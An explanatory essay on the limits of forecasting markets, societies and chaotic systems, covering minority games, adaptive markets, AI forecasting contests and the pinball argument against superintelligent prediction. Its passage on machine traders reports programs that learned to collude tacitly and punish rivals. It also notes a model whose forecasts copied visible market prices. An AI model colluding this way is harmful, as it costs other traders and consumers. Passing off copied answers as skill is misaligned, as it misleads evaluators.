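In 1997, the physicists Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In each round of their game, an odd number of players choose side A or side B, and everyone on the smaller side earns a point. If A means buying and B means selling, players earn points by selling when most players are buying and buying when most are selling.

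Players know only which side won each of the last M rounds. If M is 2, there are four possible histories: AA, AB, BA and BB. A strategy gives a choice for each history, such as B after AA and A after the other three. Each player receives a few strategies at random before the game starts. Players keep track of how many points each of their strategies would have won, and use the one with the highest score.

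Savit, Manuca and Riolo (1997), in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, found that the players' collective behaviour depends mainly on a single ratio:

α = number of possible histories ÷ number of players = 2^M ÷ N

Physicists later solved the game mathematically. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, give a critical value of α of about 0.34 when each player has two strategies and about 0.84 when each has three. For 101 players with two strategies each, a memory of five rounds gives an α of 32/101, or 0.32, just below the critical value. A memory of six rounds gives 0.63, well above it.

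Below the critical value, the players are crowded, because there are so few possible histories that many players have similar strategies. Suppose the history AB comes up and the players divide almost evenly, with A winning by chance. Every strategy that chose A after AB gains a point, so players prefer those strategies the next time AB comes up. In the simplest case, the only players who then choose B are those whose two strategies both choose B after AB, which is about a quarter of them. With 101 players, about 76 choose A and 25 choose B, so B wins and the strategies' scores are level again. A and B have each won once after AB, so the history does not help predict the winner. But the gap between the two sides was 51 players the second time, while coin tosses would typically give a gap of about 10.

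Above the critical value, there are too many histories for the players to use them all, so some histories continue to favour one side. Players are also less likely to move as a crowd, because groups with opposite strategies are about the same size and their choices largely cancel out. The gap between the sides is therefore smaller than if players tossed coins, and some players win more than half the time. *The minority game* (2007), which analyses the game from an economist's point of view, concludes that players in this range coordinate and do better than if they all chose at random.

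In the table, the game's volatility is the standard deviation, across rounds, of the gap between the sides, because the gap between buyers and sellers moves the price in a market.

| Histories per player (α) | Can the players' history predict the winner? | Volatility compared with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Far below 0.34 | No | Much higher |
| Just below 0.34 | No | Lower |
| About 0.34 | The pattern is just disappearing | Lowest |
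| Above 0.34 | Yes | Lower |
| Far above 0.34 | Yes | About the same |

### What the game implies about volatility

Volatility can fall as a market becomes less predictable, although comparing the crowded phase with the range above the critical value seems to support the idea that less predictable markets are more volatile. Suppose a market has 64 possible histories. With 101 players, some histories still help to predict the winner. As more players join, they exploit these patterns, and both predictability and volatility (relative to coin tosses) fall until there are about 190 players. After that, predictability stays at zero while volatility rises.

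The large swings in a crowded market happen because the players respond in similar ways to the same history, not because they lack information. This is another reason, besides the variance results, why volatility does not show that prices were impossible to forecast.

How predictable the game is also depends on how many past rounds the forecaster can use. Savit and colleagues studied a game in which 101 players each remembered the last four rounds. The last four results gave no clue to the next one, but the last five did. The players had created this pattern but could not see it because their memories were one round too short. In Challet and Zhang's game of 1,001 players with memories of one to ten rounds, those with longer memories generally won more, though the advantage levelled off at about six rounds.

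*From Minority Games to real markets* (Challet, Chessa and colleagues, 2001) suggests that real markets stay close to the critical value. When there are few traders, profitable patterns attract more traders until the patterns are barely detectable. In versions where traders can gain or lose capital, fat tails and clusters of large moves appear only near the critical value. This is suggestive but far from conclusive, because Lux and Marchesi's simulation produced the same features in a different way. The paper also models people who trade for business reasons rather than to beat the market, and their regular habits supply the patterns that speculators profit from.

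The minority game leaves out an important way to make money, which is to buy before the crowd does. Yeung and Zhang describe a version in which some traders expect price moves to reverse and others expect them to continue. The larger group tends to make its own expectation come true. The minority game therefore describes only some of the competition in a real market.

### The adaptive markets hypothesis

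Andrew Lo, a financial economist at MIT, proposed the adaptive markets hypothesis in 2004 to reconcile the efficient-market hypothesis with evidence that investors make mistakes. In Lo's account, investors use rules of thumb that have worked before and change them when they fail. Those who do badly for too long leave the market. A market's efficiency depends on how many traders compete in it, what kinds of traders they are, and how much profit is available. A pattern can disappear when many traders exploit it and reappear after they leave.

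Lo measured the correlation between one month's US share return and the next over successive five-year periods. Returns were closer to a random walk in the 1950s than in the early 1990s, even though investors had far better computers and data by the 1990s. This fits the idea that efficiency does not steadily increase, but the evidence is weak. A correlation measured over 60 months would have a standard error of about 0.13 even if returns were random, so some of the changes between periods must be chance.

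Stronger evidence comes from a strategy that Lo studied with Amir Khandani. Each day it bought shares that had just underperformed the market and bet against those that had outperformed it. Its average daily return before trading costs fell from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007, as more funds adopted similar methods.

Critics object that the adaptive markets hypothesis is too loose to test, because it can explain a pattern that lasts by saying investors have not adapted yet and one that disappears by saying they have. Defenders of the efficient-market hypothesis can also say that it always allowed for some predictability. Timmermann and Granger had already described an efficient market as one where patterns may exist for a while but disappear once many investors find them. Changes in the return that investors require could also make returns more predictable in some periods than in others.

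The criticism is fair when applied to the general statement, which rules out very little. It is less fair when applied to particular claims that follow from the statement, because researchers can test them. One such claim is that a strategy's profits should fall as money flows into it and recover after the money leaves. The fall between 1995 and 2007 supports the predicted decline for one strategy, but doesn't show whether profits recover after money leaves.

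### Markets full of learning machines

If machines do most of the trading, they could remove the remaining patterns from prices or create new ones. Barucca and Morone consider the first possibility. A neural network can in principle approximate almost any relationship between information and prices, and cheap computing makes such networks available to every trader. If all traders use them, prices may reach a state Barucca and Morone call AI-efficiency, in which not even an AI can find a profitable strategy and traders compete only to react first to news.

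They also describe the opposite outcome, in which economies and markets grow more complicated faster than AI traders can adapt, but give no evidence about which is more likely. The argument for AI-efficiency relies on mathematical guarantees that hold only with enough data and successful training. Traders in individual shares may have nearly enough data, but forecasters of the whole market do not.

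In *The Algorithmic Market Hypothesis*, Simonian (2026) expects AI to make markets less predictable rather than more efficient. The hypothesis is that prices reflect "the dominant algorithmic interpretation of information". If most large investors use similar models, prices reflect any mistake those models share.

When signals are easy to test, investors could also create price patterns that have no basis in company earnings. An investor who tests 10,000 worthless signals will find hundreds that look significant by chance. Other investors with the same data and similar models will find many of the same ones. When they all buy shares based on a false signal, the price rises and the signal seems to work, which attracts more buyers. The company's earnings have not risen, so later buyers overpay and lose money when the price eventually falls.

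Such signals are hard to weed out, because an AI company may replace a model long before anyone has collected enough returns to judge its forecasts. Simonian accepts that prices cannot drift away from company profits forever, since shareholders eventually receive dividends or a payment when someone buys the company. But Simonian's proposed remedy, training models to disagree with one another, would be costly for a fund if the popular signal kept working for a few more years.

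Simonian supports these claims with reasoning and hypothetical simulations, not market data. Better evidence of crowding comes from August 2007, when many American funds that chose shares by computer suddenly lost money. Khandani and Lo's strategy lost 6.85% over three days and gained 5.92% on the fourth, with no obvious news to explain it. They concluded that many funds held similar shares, and that hurried selling by one or more of them moved prices, causing losses that led others to sell. They inferred this without seeing the funds' holdings, but the quick recovery fits forced selling much better than bad news about the companies. The AI agents in Wang's simulation of the 2020 crash also behaved alike, selling as prices fell. If they had managed enough real money, their selling would have deepened the fall.

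Machines could also leave errors in prices by learning not to compete. In a simulation published by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020, programs set prices for rival firms by trial and error. The programs learned to charge more than competing firms would, and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they had no way to communicate.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji ran a similar experiment with trading programs in a market based on Kyle's model of insider trading. When there was little noise trading, the programs learned to trade cautiously and to punish any rival that seemed to trade too much. When there was a lot of noise trading, a few bad losses led them all to avoid large trades, even when these would have been profitable on average. In both cases they earned more than they would have by competing with each other, and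 prices reflected less of their private information.

Kyle's model gives an idea of how much this could matter. In a single round of trading, an insider with no rivals leaves half the error in the price on average. If n insiders with the same information compete, they leave only 1/(n + 1) of it. Ten competing insiders would leave about 9% of the error, but ten who learned to act as one would leave 50%. With the earlier numbers, acting as one would also raise their combined expected profit from about $5,750 to $10,000. Other traders could not profit from the remaining error by studying past prices, because the market makers would still set each price at their best estimate given the orders.

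These experiments show that collusion does not require intent, but they used simple programs that trained in the same unchanging market for very many rounds. Real traders face changing conditions and new rivals, and a newcomer who traded more aggressively could take much of the profit. Collusion is therefore most plausible where a few firms compete repeatedly in the same market. High-frequency trading comes close to these conditions, since a handful of firms dominate the speed races.

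## What markets show about predicting other human-built systems

People have tried harder to forecast markets than any other system they have built, and few have made money from it. Some take this as a lesson about every other large human system. Their argument runs:

1. Markets are complex systems that people built.
2. Nobody can predict markets.
3. Economies, politics, technologies and institutions are also complex systems that people built.
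4. Therefore nobody can predict those either, and a far more intelligent forecaster would do no better.

The two premises about complexity are reasonable. The claim that nobody can predict markets holds fairly well for the direction of prices, but not for the size of price moves or the chance of a crash after an industry boom.

The larger weakness is that the conclusion follows only if markets are hard to forecast because they are complex, but most of the difficulty comes from competition. In American football's National Football League, the favourite wins roughly two games in three. Bookmakers also take bets on whether the favourite will win by more than a set number of points, and they adjust that number when too much money arrives on one side. Favourites beat the margin only about half the time. Both predictions concern the same games, so complexity can't explain why the winner is fairly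 easy to predict while the margin bet is close to a coin toss.

### Three questions about a system

In most systems, nobody profits from making a predictable event less predictable. One can judge how far the lesson of markets applies to another system by asking whether its parts react to forecasts, whether anyone profits by removing patterns, and whether small disturbances grow.

| System | Do its parts react to forecasts? | Does anyone profit by removing patterns? | Does small noise grow? |
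|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | Strongly | Yes, within seconds or days | Sometimes, as in a crash |
| Electricity demand | A little | Only at expensive peaks | Rarely |
| Road traffic | Yes | Drivers do, by switching routes | Yes, on crowded roads |
| Software failures | Engineers and attackers do | Yes, by fixing known faults | Yes, if one fault can spread |
| Elections | Somewhat | Parties do, in close races | Mostly in close races |
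| Cultural hits | Yes | Partly, by copying successes | Yes |

Grid operators usually forecast the next day's electricity demand to within a few percent. Suppose a million households each use 1 kilowatt on average, with a standard deviation of 1 kilowatt. If they switch appliances on independently, total demand averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of 1 megawatt, or 0.1%. The remaining variation comes mostly from things that affect everyone at once, such as cold weather, which forecasters can predict. Demand became harder to forecast where companies could save money by acting on the forecasts. For years, part of a large British company's grid charges depended on its use during the three half-hours of highest demand each winter. Companies bought forecasts of those peaks and cut their use when one was due, which sometimes moved the peak.

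Rush hour happens even though everyone knows when it is, because people have to get to work. The choice between two routes is more like a market. The British transport researcher John Wardrop proposed in 1952 that drivers switch until all the routes in use take equally long. So it is easy to predict that a journey will take longer at 8 a.m. than at 11 a.m., but hard to predict which of two popular routes will be quicker. The timing of a particular jam can also depend on tiny causes. In 2008 Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues asked 22 drivers to go round a 230-metre circular track at a steady speed. Small differences between the cars grew until some had to stop, though nothing was blocking the road.

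Software engineers, like traders, remove the patterns they find. Once they fix a fault that crashes a program every leap day, the remaining failures are the ones they did not foresee. But fixing faults makes failures rarer, whereas removing patterns does not stop share prices from moving when news arrives.

Political parties spend money and effort on races that polls show to be close, and they adjust their policies to win over undecided voters, which pulls national contests towards an even split. Where one party is far ahead, its rivals mostly give up, and the result stays easy to forecast. Will Jennings and Christopher Wlezien examined polls from 351 elections in 45 countries and reported in 2018 that the average error shortly before the vote was about two percentage points. An error of that size can make a forecast of the winner wrong when the lead is one point, but rarely when it is 15.

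### Lives that nobody bets against

If competition among traders were the only obstacle to prediction, people's lives should be easy to forecast, because no trading removes the predictable patterns in, for example, a child's school grades. Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested this in the Fragile Families Challenge (2020). They gave 160 research teams data on about 4,000 American families from a child's birth to age nine, with nearly 13,000 variables for each family. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's grades and whether the family had been evicted. The organisers scored the forecasts against outcomes they had withheld.

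*Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025), a review, reports that the best R² on those answers was around 0.2 for a few of the outcomes, and that complex models hardly improved on very simple ones. For the other outcomes, the R² was about 0.05. An R² of 0.2 reduces the typical error by only 11%, because √0.8 is about 0.89, but it is nearly fifty times the 0.43% that Campbell and Thompson got for monthly share returns. The comparison is rough because the forecasts cover different periods. Still, it fits the view that competition removes predictability that survives elsewhere, and it shows that much remains hard to predict even without competition.

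The review attributes part of the difficulty to events in the years between the last survey and the outcome, such as a parent losing a job or a child changing schools. It also notes that all the teams made similar errors on the same children, and concludes that some people are inherently hard to predict. The similar errors show that a cleverer algorithm would have made little difference, but they don't show that the children were inherently hard to predict, because the teams all used the same data. If the file omitted a teacher's help or a parent's illness, every team would have missed it, whether or not a better-informed observer could have known.

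*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) draws a narrower conclusion. Forecasts of many individual outcomes are better than chance but usually poor, at least with the data researchers typically have, and larger samples or more informative variables might improve some of them. Later work gives evidence on both sides:

- *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) extends the result well beyond the original six, and again finds that machine learning adds little to a simple procedure.
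- *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) casts doubt on the hope that more records will solve the problem.
- *LifeSentence* (2026) describes survey answers to a language model in ordinary sentences. What the model has already learned about schooling, work and illness helps to make up for a small sample, and its predictions are competitive with those of other methods.

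In 2024, Savcisens and colleagues used records of jobs, income and health for millions of Danes to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years, and were right about 78% of the time. They tested this on a group in which about half had died, a far higher share than in the general population. Suppose 2% of a population will die, and the model correctly identifies 78% of those who will and 78% of those who won't. Of 10,000 people, it flags 156 who will die and 2,156 who will live, so someone it flags has about a 7% chance of dying. That is useful to an insurer, which deals with many people, but one person can learn very little from it.

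### Hits before and after they start

Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts had earlier built a website where about 14,000 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest joined one of eight separate groups and saw how often earlier members of their group had downloaded each song, so the same songs competed eight times. Seeing the counts made the popular songs more popular and the outcome less predictable. One song came first in one group and 40th in another. The songs that people liked best without seeing the counts rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but within those limits a song's rank depended on chance.

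Posts on social media spread in a similar way. Suppose each post in a chain leads to 0.9 further posts on average. The average chain, including the original, then has 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 posts. If the number of reposts follows a Poisson distribution, which is commonly used for counts of rare independent events, the standard deviation of the total is 30, and 41% of the originals get no reposts. Raising 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the average to 20. A forecaster who misjudges a post's appeal by 5% can therefore be wrong by half about the expected size of the chain. Even a forecaster who judged the appeal perfectly could not predict the size of a single chain closely, because it depends so much on chance.

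Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, tried to separate these two sources of error. Their best models explained less than half of the variance in the size of Twitter cascades (chains of reposts), despite detailed information about the users, the content and past successes. They then simulated posts spreading through a similar network. Much better forecasts were possible there, but only if all the posts were equally appealing and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. They concluded that the real limit on accuracy was probably not far above what their models had achieved, and lower for social systems with worse data. The simulation supports this for forecasts made before a post has spread, though that support depends on how closely the simulated network matched Twitter.

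Forecasting is easier once a cascade is under way. *Can Cascades be Predicted?* (2014) tests how well models predict whether a Facebook photograph that has already been shared a certain number of times will end up with more or fewer shares than the median photograph that got that far. Guessing would be right half the time, and the best model was right nearly 80% of the time. How quickly people first shared a photograph was among the strongest clues. A publisher can use this by printing few copies at first and more when sales take off, without knowing in advance which book will sell.

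### Forecasting tournaments

The best evidence on political prediction comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. In 2005 he reported that, on average, the experts' forecasts were hardly better than giving every possible outcome the same chance, and worse than simple statistical rules.

A research agency of the US intelligence services ran a later tournament from 2011 to 2015, with more encouraging results. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers, and the most accurate 2%, whom they called superforecasters, continued to do well in later years. In randomised experiments within the project, a short course in probability and working in teams each made people more accurate. Experts in the 1990s had therefore been well short of the best accuracy possible. However, most of the questions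 were about events within a year. In Tetlock's earlier data, accuracy fell towards chance at about five years, much as weather forecasts do after two weeks.

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. In 2010 Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on football games and 6% on film receipts. Reeves thinks this suggests that such models may already be close to the limit of possible accuracy.

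Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports are a bad guide because leagues deliberately make them hard to predict. Salary caps and the sharing out of new players keep teams evenly matched, since few people would watch a game if they already knew who would win. On the sports questions, prediction markets improved on the 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points. Professional forecasters at Metaculus, a forecasting website, improved on it by 0.13 on mostly political questions. Some of that gap arises because political questions include easy ones, such as whether the United States will bomb Canada next month, but this is part of the article's point that much of politics is predictable because nobody works to keep it uncertain.

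### A prediction about prediction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They expect such forecasts to have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster can remove, and think that people are already close to that limit. They concede that their prediction is hard to make precise, because it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as misjudging how confident to be.

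Metaculus has tested the question by giving AI bots and ten professional forecasters the same questions. It hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots and combines the top ten bots into a team. On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability for the actual outcome to the professional team's. For example, the bots score about −20 if they gave 65% to the actual outcome and the professionals gave it 80%. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the bot team's record.

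| Season | Bot team's average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are too small to distinguish from luck. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* rest on only 99 shared questions. In spring, nine of the ten professionals each beat every bot, but in summer only four did. Adding more bots did not help, and a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08.

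The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports a similar result from a separate test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* responds that the superforecasters' baseline dates from 2024, when they worked mostly alone and updated little, and that teams do better. It also notes that in an earlier round one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a financial interest in the dispute, but the institute concedes that the old baseline grows less reliable with time. The objection about copying market prices is also sound, because a program that does this can match skilled people without showing that it could forecast anything itself. The Metaculus comparison is stronger evidence because its professionals answered the same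 questions in the same season, and the bots could not see their forecasts.

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, wrote in August that AI forecasters were now close to the best people, having argued a year earlier that they could not compete. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, thinks their main advantage is diligence. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. For another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel plans. In half an hour it can do research that would take de Neufville a week.

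These results are consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but they would look the same if AI were at the human level now and still improving. There is a simple reason to think forecasts can still improve. Suppose two events both happen. The professionals gave them 80% and 60%, and the bots gave 60% and 80%, so the teams tie. Averaging their forecasts would have given 70% both times and beaten each team by about one point per question. The average wins whenever two teams tie but disagree, because the logarithm is concave. In spring 2026 the professionals had the better score on 64% of the questions, and the bots nearly made up the difference with larger wins on the rest, so the teams disagreed often and neither was at the limit of accuracy.

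Astral Codex Ten guesses how much better than skilled forecasters an AI could be by looking at past advances, such as the gap between chess programs and grandmasters. Suppose skilled forecasters have brought a prediction market to 50% on an event that will happen. By these guesses, the best possible AI would on average give it a probability between 54% and 62%. The analogies are loose, since chess has fixed rules and no hidden facts, but they show that a forecaster could be far better than any person and still be unsure about most things.

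Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that other kinds of question are now the harder test for AI programs. About a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a market crash. They are also poor at forecasting progress in AI. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, that year, but AI did solve one.

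Politics also involves people who hide what they are doing and do things they have not done before. Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* recalls that American analysts concluded in 1962 that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles in Cuba, partly because it had never done such a thing. A system trained on the past would tend to make the same mistake. But human analysts made this one, and they lacked photographs because spy planes had not flown over the island for 38 days. One flight settled the question, so their error came from missing information rather than chance.

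Poor human forecasts may also reflect poor training conditions. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala cites the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions in which experience produces skill, such as weather forecasting and chess, and those in which it does not, such as stockbroking and intelligence analysis. Shanteau attributed much of the difference to whether the work is repetitive and gives quick feedback. A program that practises on thousands of past questions gets more repetition and feedback than any analyst does. Sotala accepts that prediction has limits, but points out that their existence is no reason to think people are near them.

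### Pinball and the limits of any intelligence

The strongest claim in the original argument is that even a far greater intelligence could not predict human systems. Market evidence alone cannot support this claim, because it concerns traders of roughly similar ability. Physics offers a better argument. In a chaotic system, any measurement error grows exponentially, so even an almost perfect measurement soon becomes useless. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature, and to which nothing would be uncertain. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues that such an intellect would need perfect measurements.

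A simplified pinball table shows how soon. Three round bumpers, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand with gaps L of 5 cm between them, and a ball bounces among them without friction. Suppose a forecaster's estimate of the ball's path is off to one side by a distance d. Because the bumper is curved, the ball strikes a part of it that faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles the difference in direction to 2d/R. By the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next bumper, the error has grown to at least

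2L/R × d = 5d

Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An initial error the size of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows after 12 bounces to at least 5¹² × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, or 2.4 cm, which is more than the bumper's radius. The forecaster can no longer tell whether the ball will hit the next bumper or miss it. Better instruments help very little. A forecaster who begins with an error of a thousandth of a millimetre can predict about six bounces, and measuring ten thousand times more precisely adds about six more. Quantum physics prevents anyone from fixing both the position and the speed of the ball much more exactly than that, so a greater intelligence would face the same limit.

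This argument is sound for one kind of forecast, the exact path of an undisturbed ball. Heninger and Johnson accept that a forecaster can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system, such as how long balls stay among the bumpers on average, unless those statistics themselves change unpredictably. They also acknowledge that proving anything about messier systems is much harder. They think chaos in the brain likely makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable, though nobody knows how much microscopic disturbances in the brain affect what people do. Even if these disturbances do affect individuals, a crowd may still be easy to forecast, as it is when a million households switch on their kettles.

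A second reply is that players don't need to predict the ball's path to play well. Good pinball players catch the ball on a flipper, bring it to rest and aim it at a ramp that scores points, which keeps it away from the bumpers, where errors grow. A machine could also steer the ball among the bumpers. If it measured the ball's position to a tenth of a millimetre after each bounce and corrected the course, the error would grow fivefold to only about half a millimetre by the next bumper, however long the game lasted. The table's owner could even move the bumpers.

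The same sensitivity that makes a system hard to forecast far ahead can make it easier to steer, because a small push has a large effect, but this helps only those with the power to act. Central banks have some of this power over markets. In September 2011 the Swiss National Bank announced that it would not let the euro fall below 1.20 francs, and promised to buy as many euros as necessary. For more than three years, anyone could forecast that limit on the exchange rate. When the bank gave up the policy in January 2015, the franc rose by roughly a fifth against the euro in a day. The bank had made the rate predictable by controlling it, but only for as long as it was willing to keep buying euros.

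People built railways and eradicated smallpox even though weather, traffic and brains were just as chaotic then as now, so chaos does not make planning futile. A greater intelligence would gain little only if people had already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world, and a theorem about the chaotic motion of bouncing balls cannot show that they have.

### Which inferences survive

The safest inference is that no forecaster, however intelligent, can foresee everything about a market or a society. Chaos alone is enough to support this, because some outcomes depend on disturbances too small to measure.

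In markets, when many people can see and exploit an advantage, their actions tend to remove it. This applies to betting margins and the choice between two routes to work as well as to share prices. It is a reason to distrust simple tips about any of them, but it doesn't stop someone from exploiting an advantage that others cannot see.

Many social outcomes will probably also stay hard to forecast where there is no competition, especially years ahead or before a trend has started. The studies of families and cascades support this directly, and finance adds very little evidence.

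It is not yet known whether trained people are already close to the limit in forecasting politics. Narayanan and Kapoor's case will become much stronger if the bots remain level with the professionals for several seasons while the underlying models improve, but a clear and lasting lead for the bots would refute it.

The record of markets does not support the strongest inference drawn from it, that even a far greater intelligence could not usefully predict or steer economies and politics. That inference would need evidence that nearly all the remaining uncertainty in these systems is chance, and that no one could reduce it by gathering better facts or intervening. Markets don't provide this evidence, because competition would make their price changes hard to forecast whether or not it were true.
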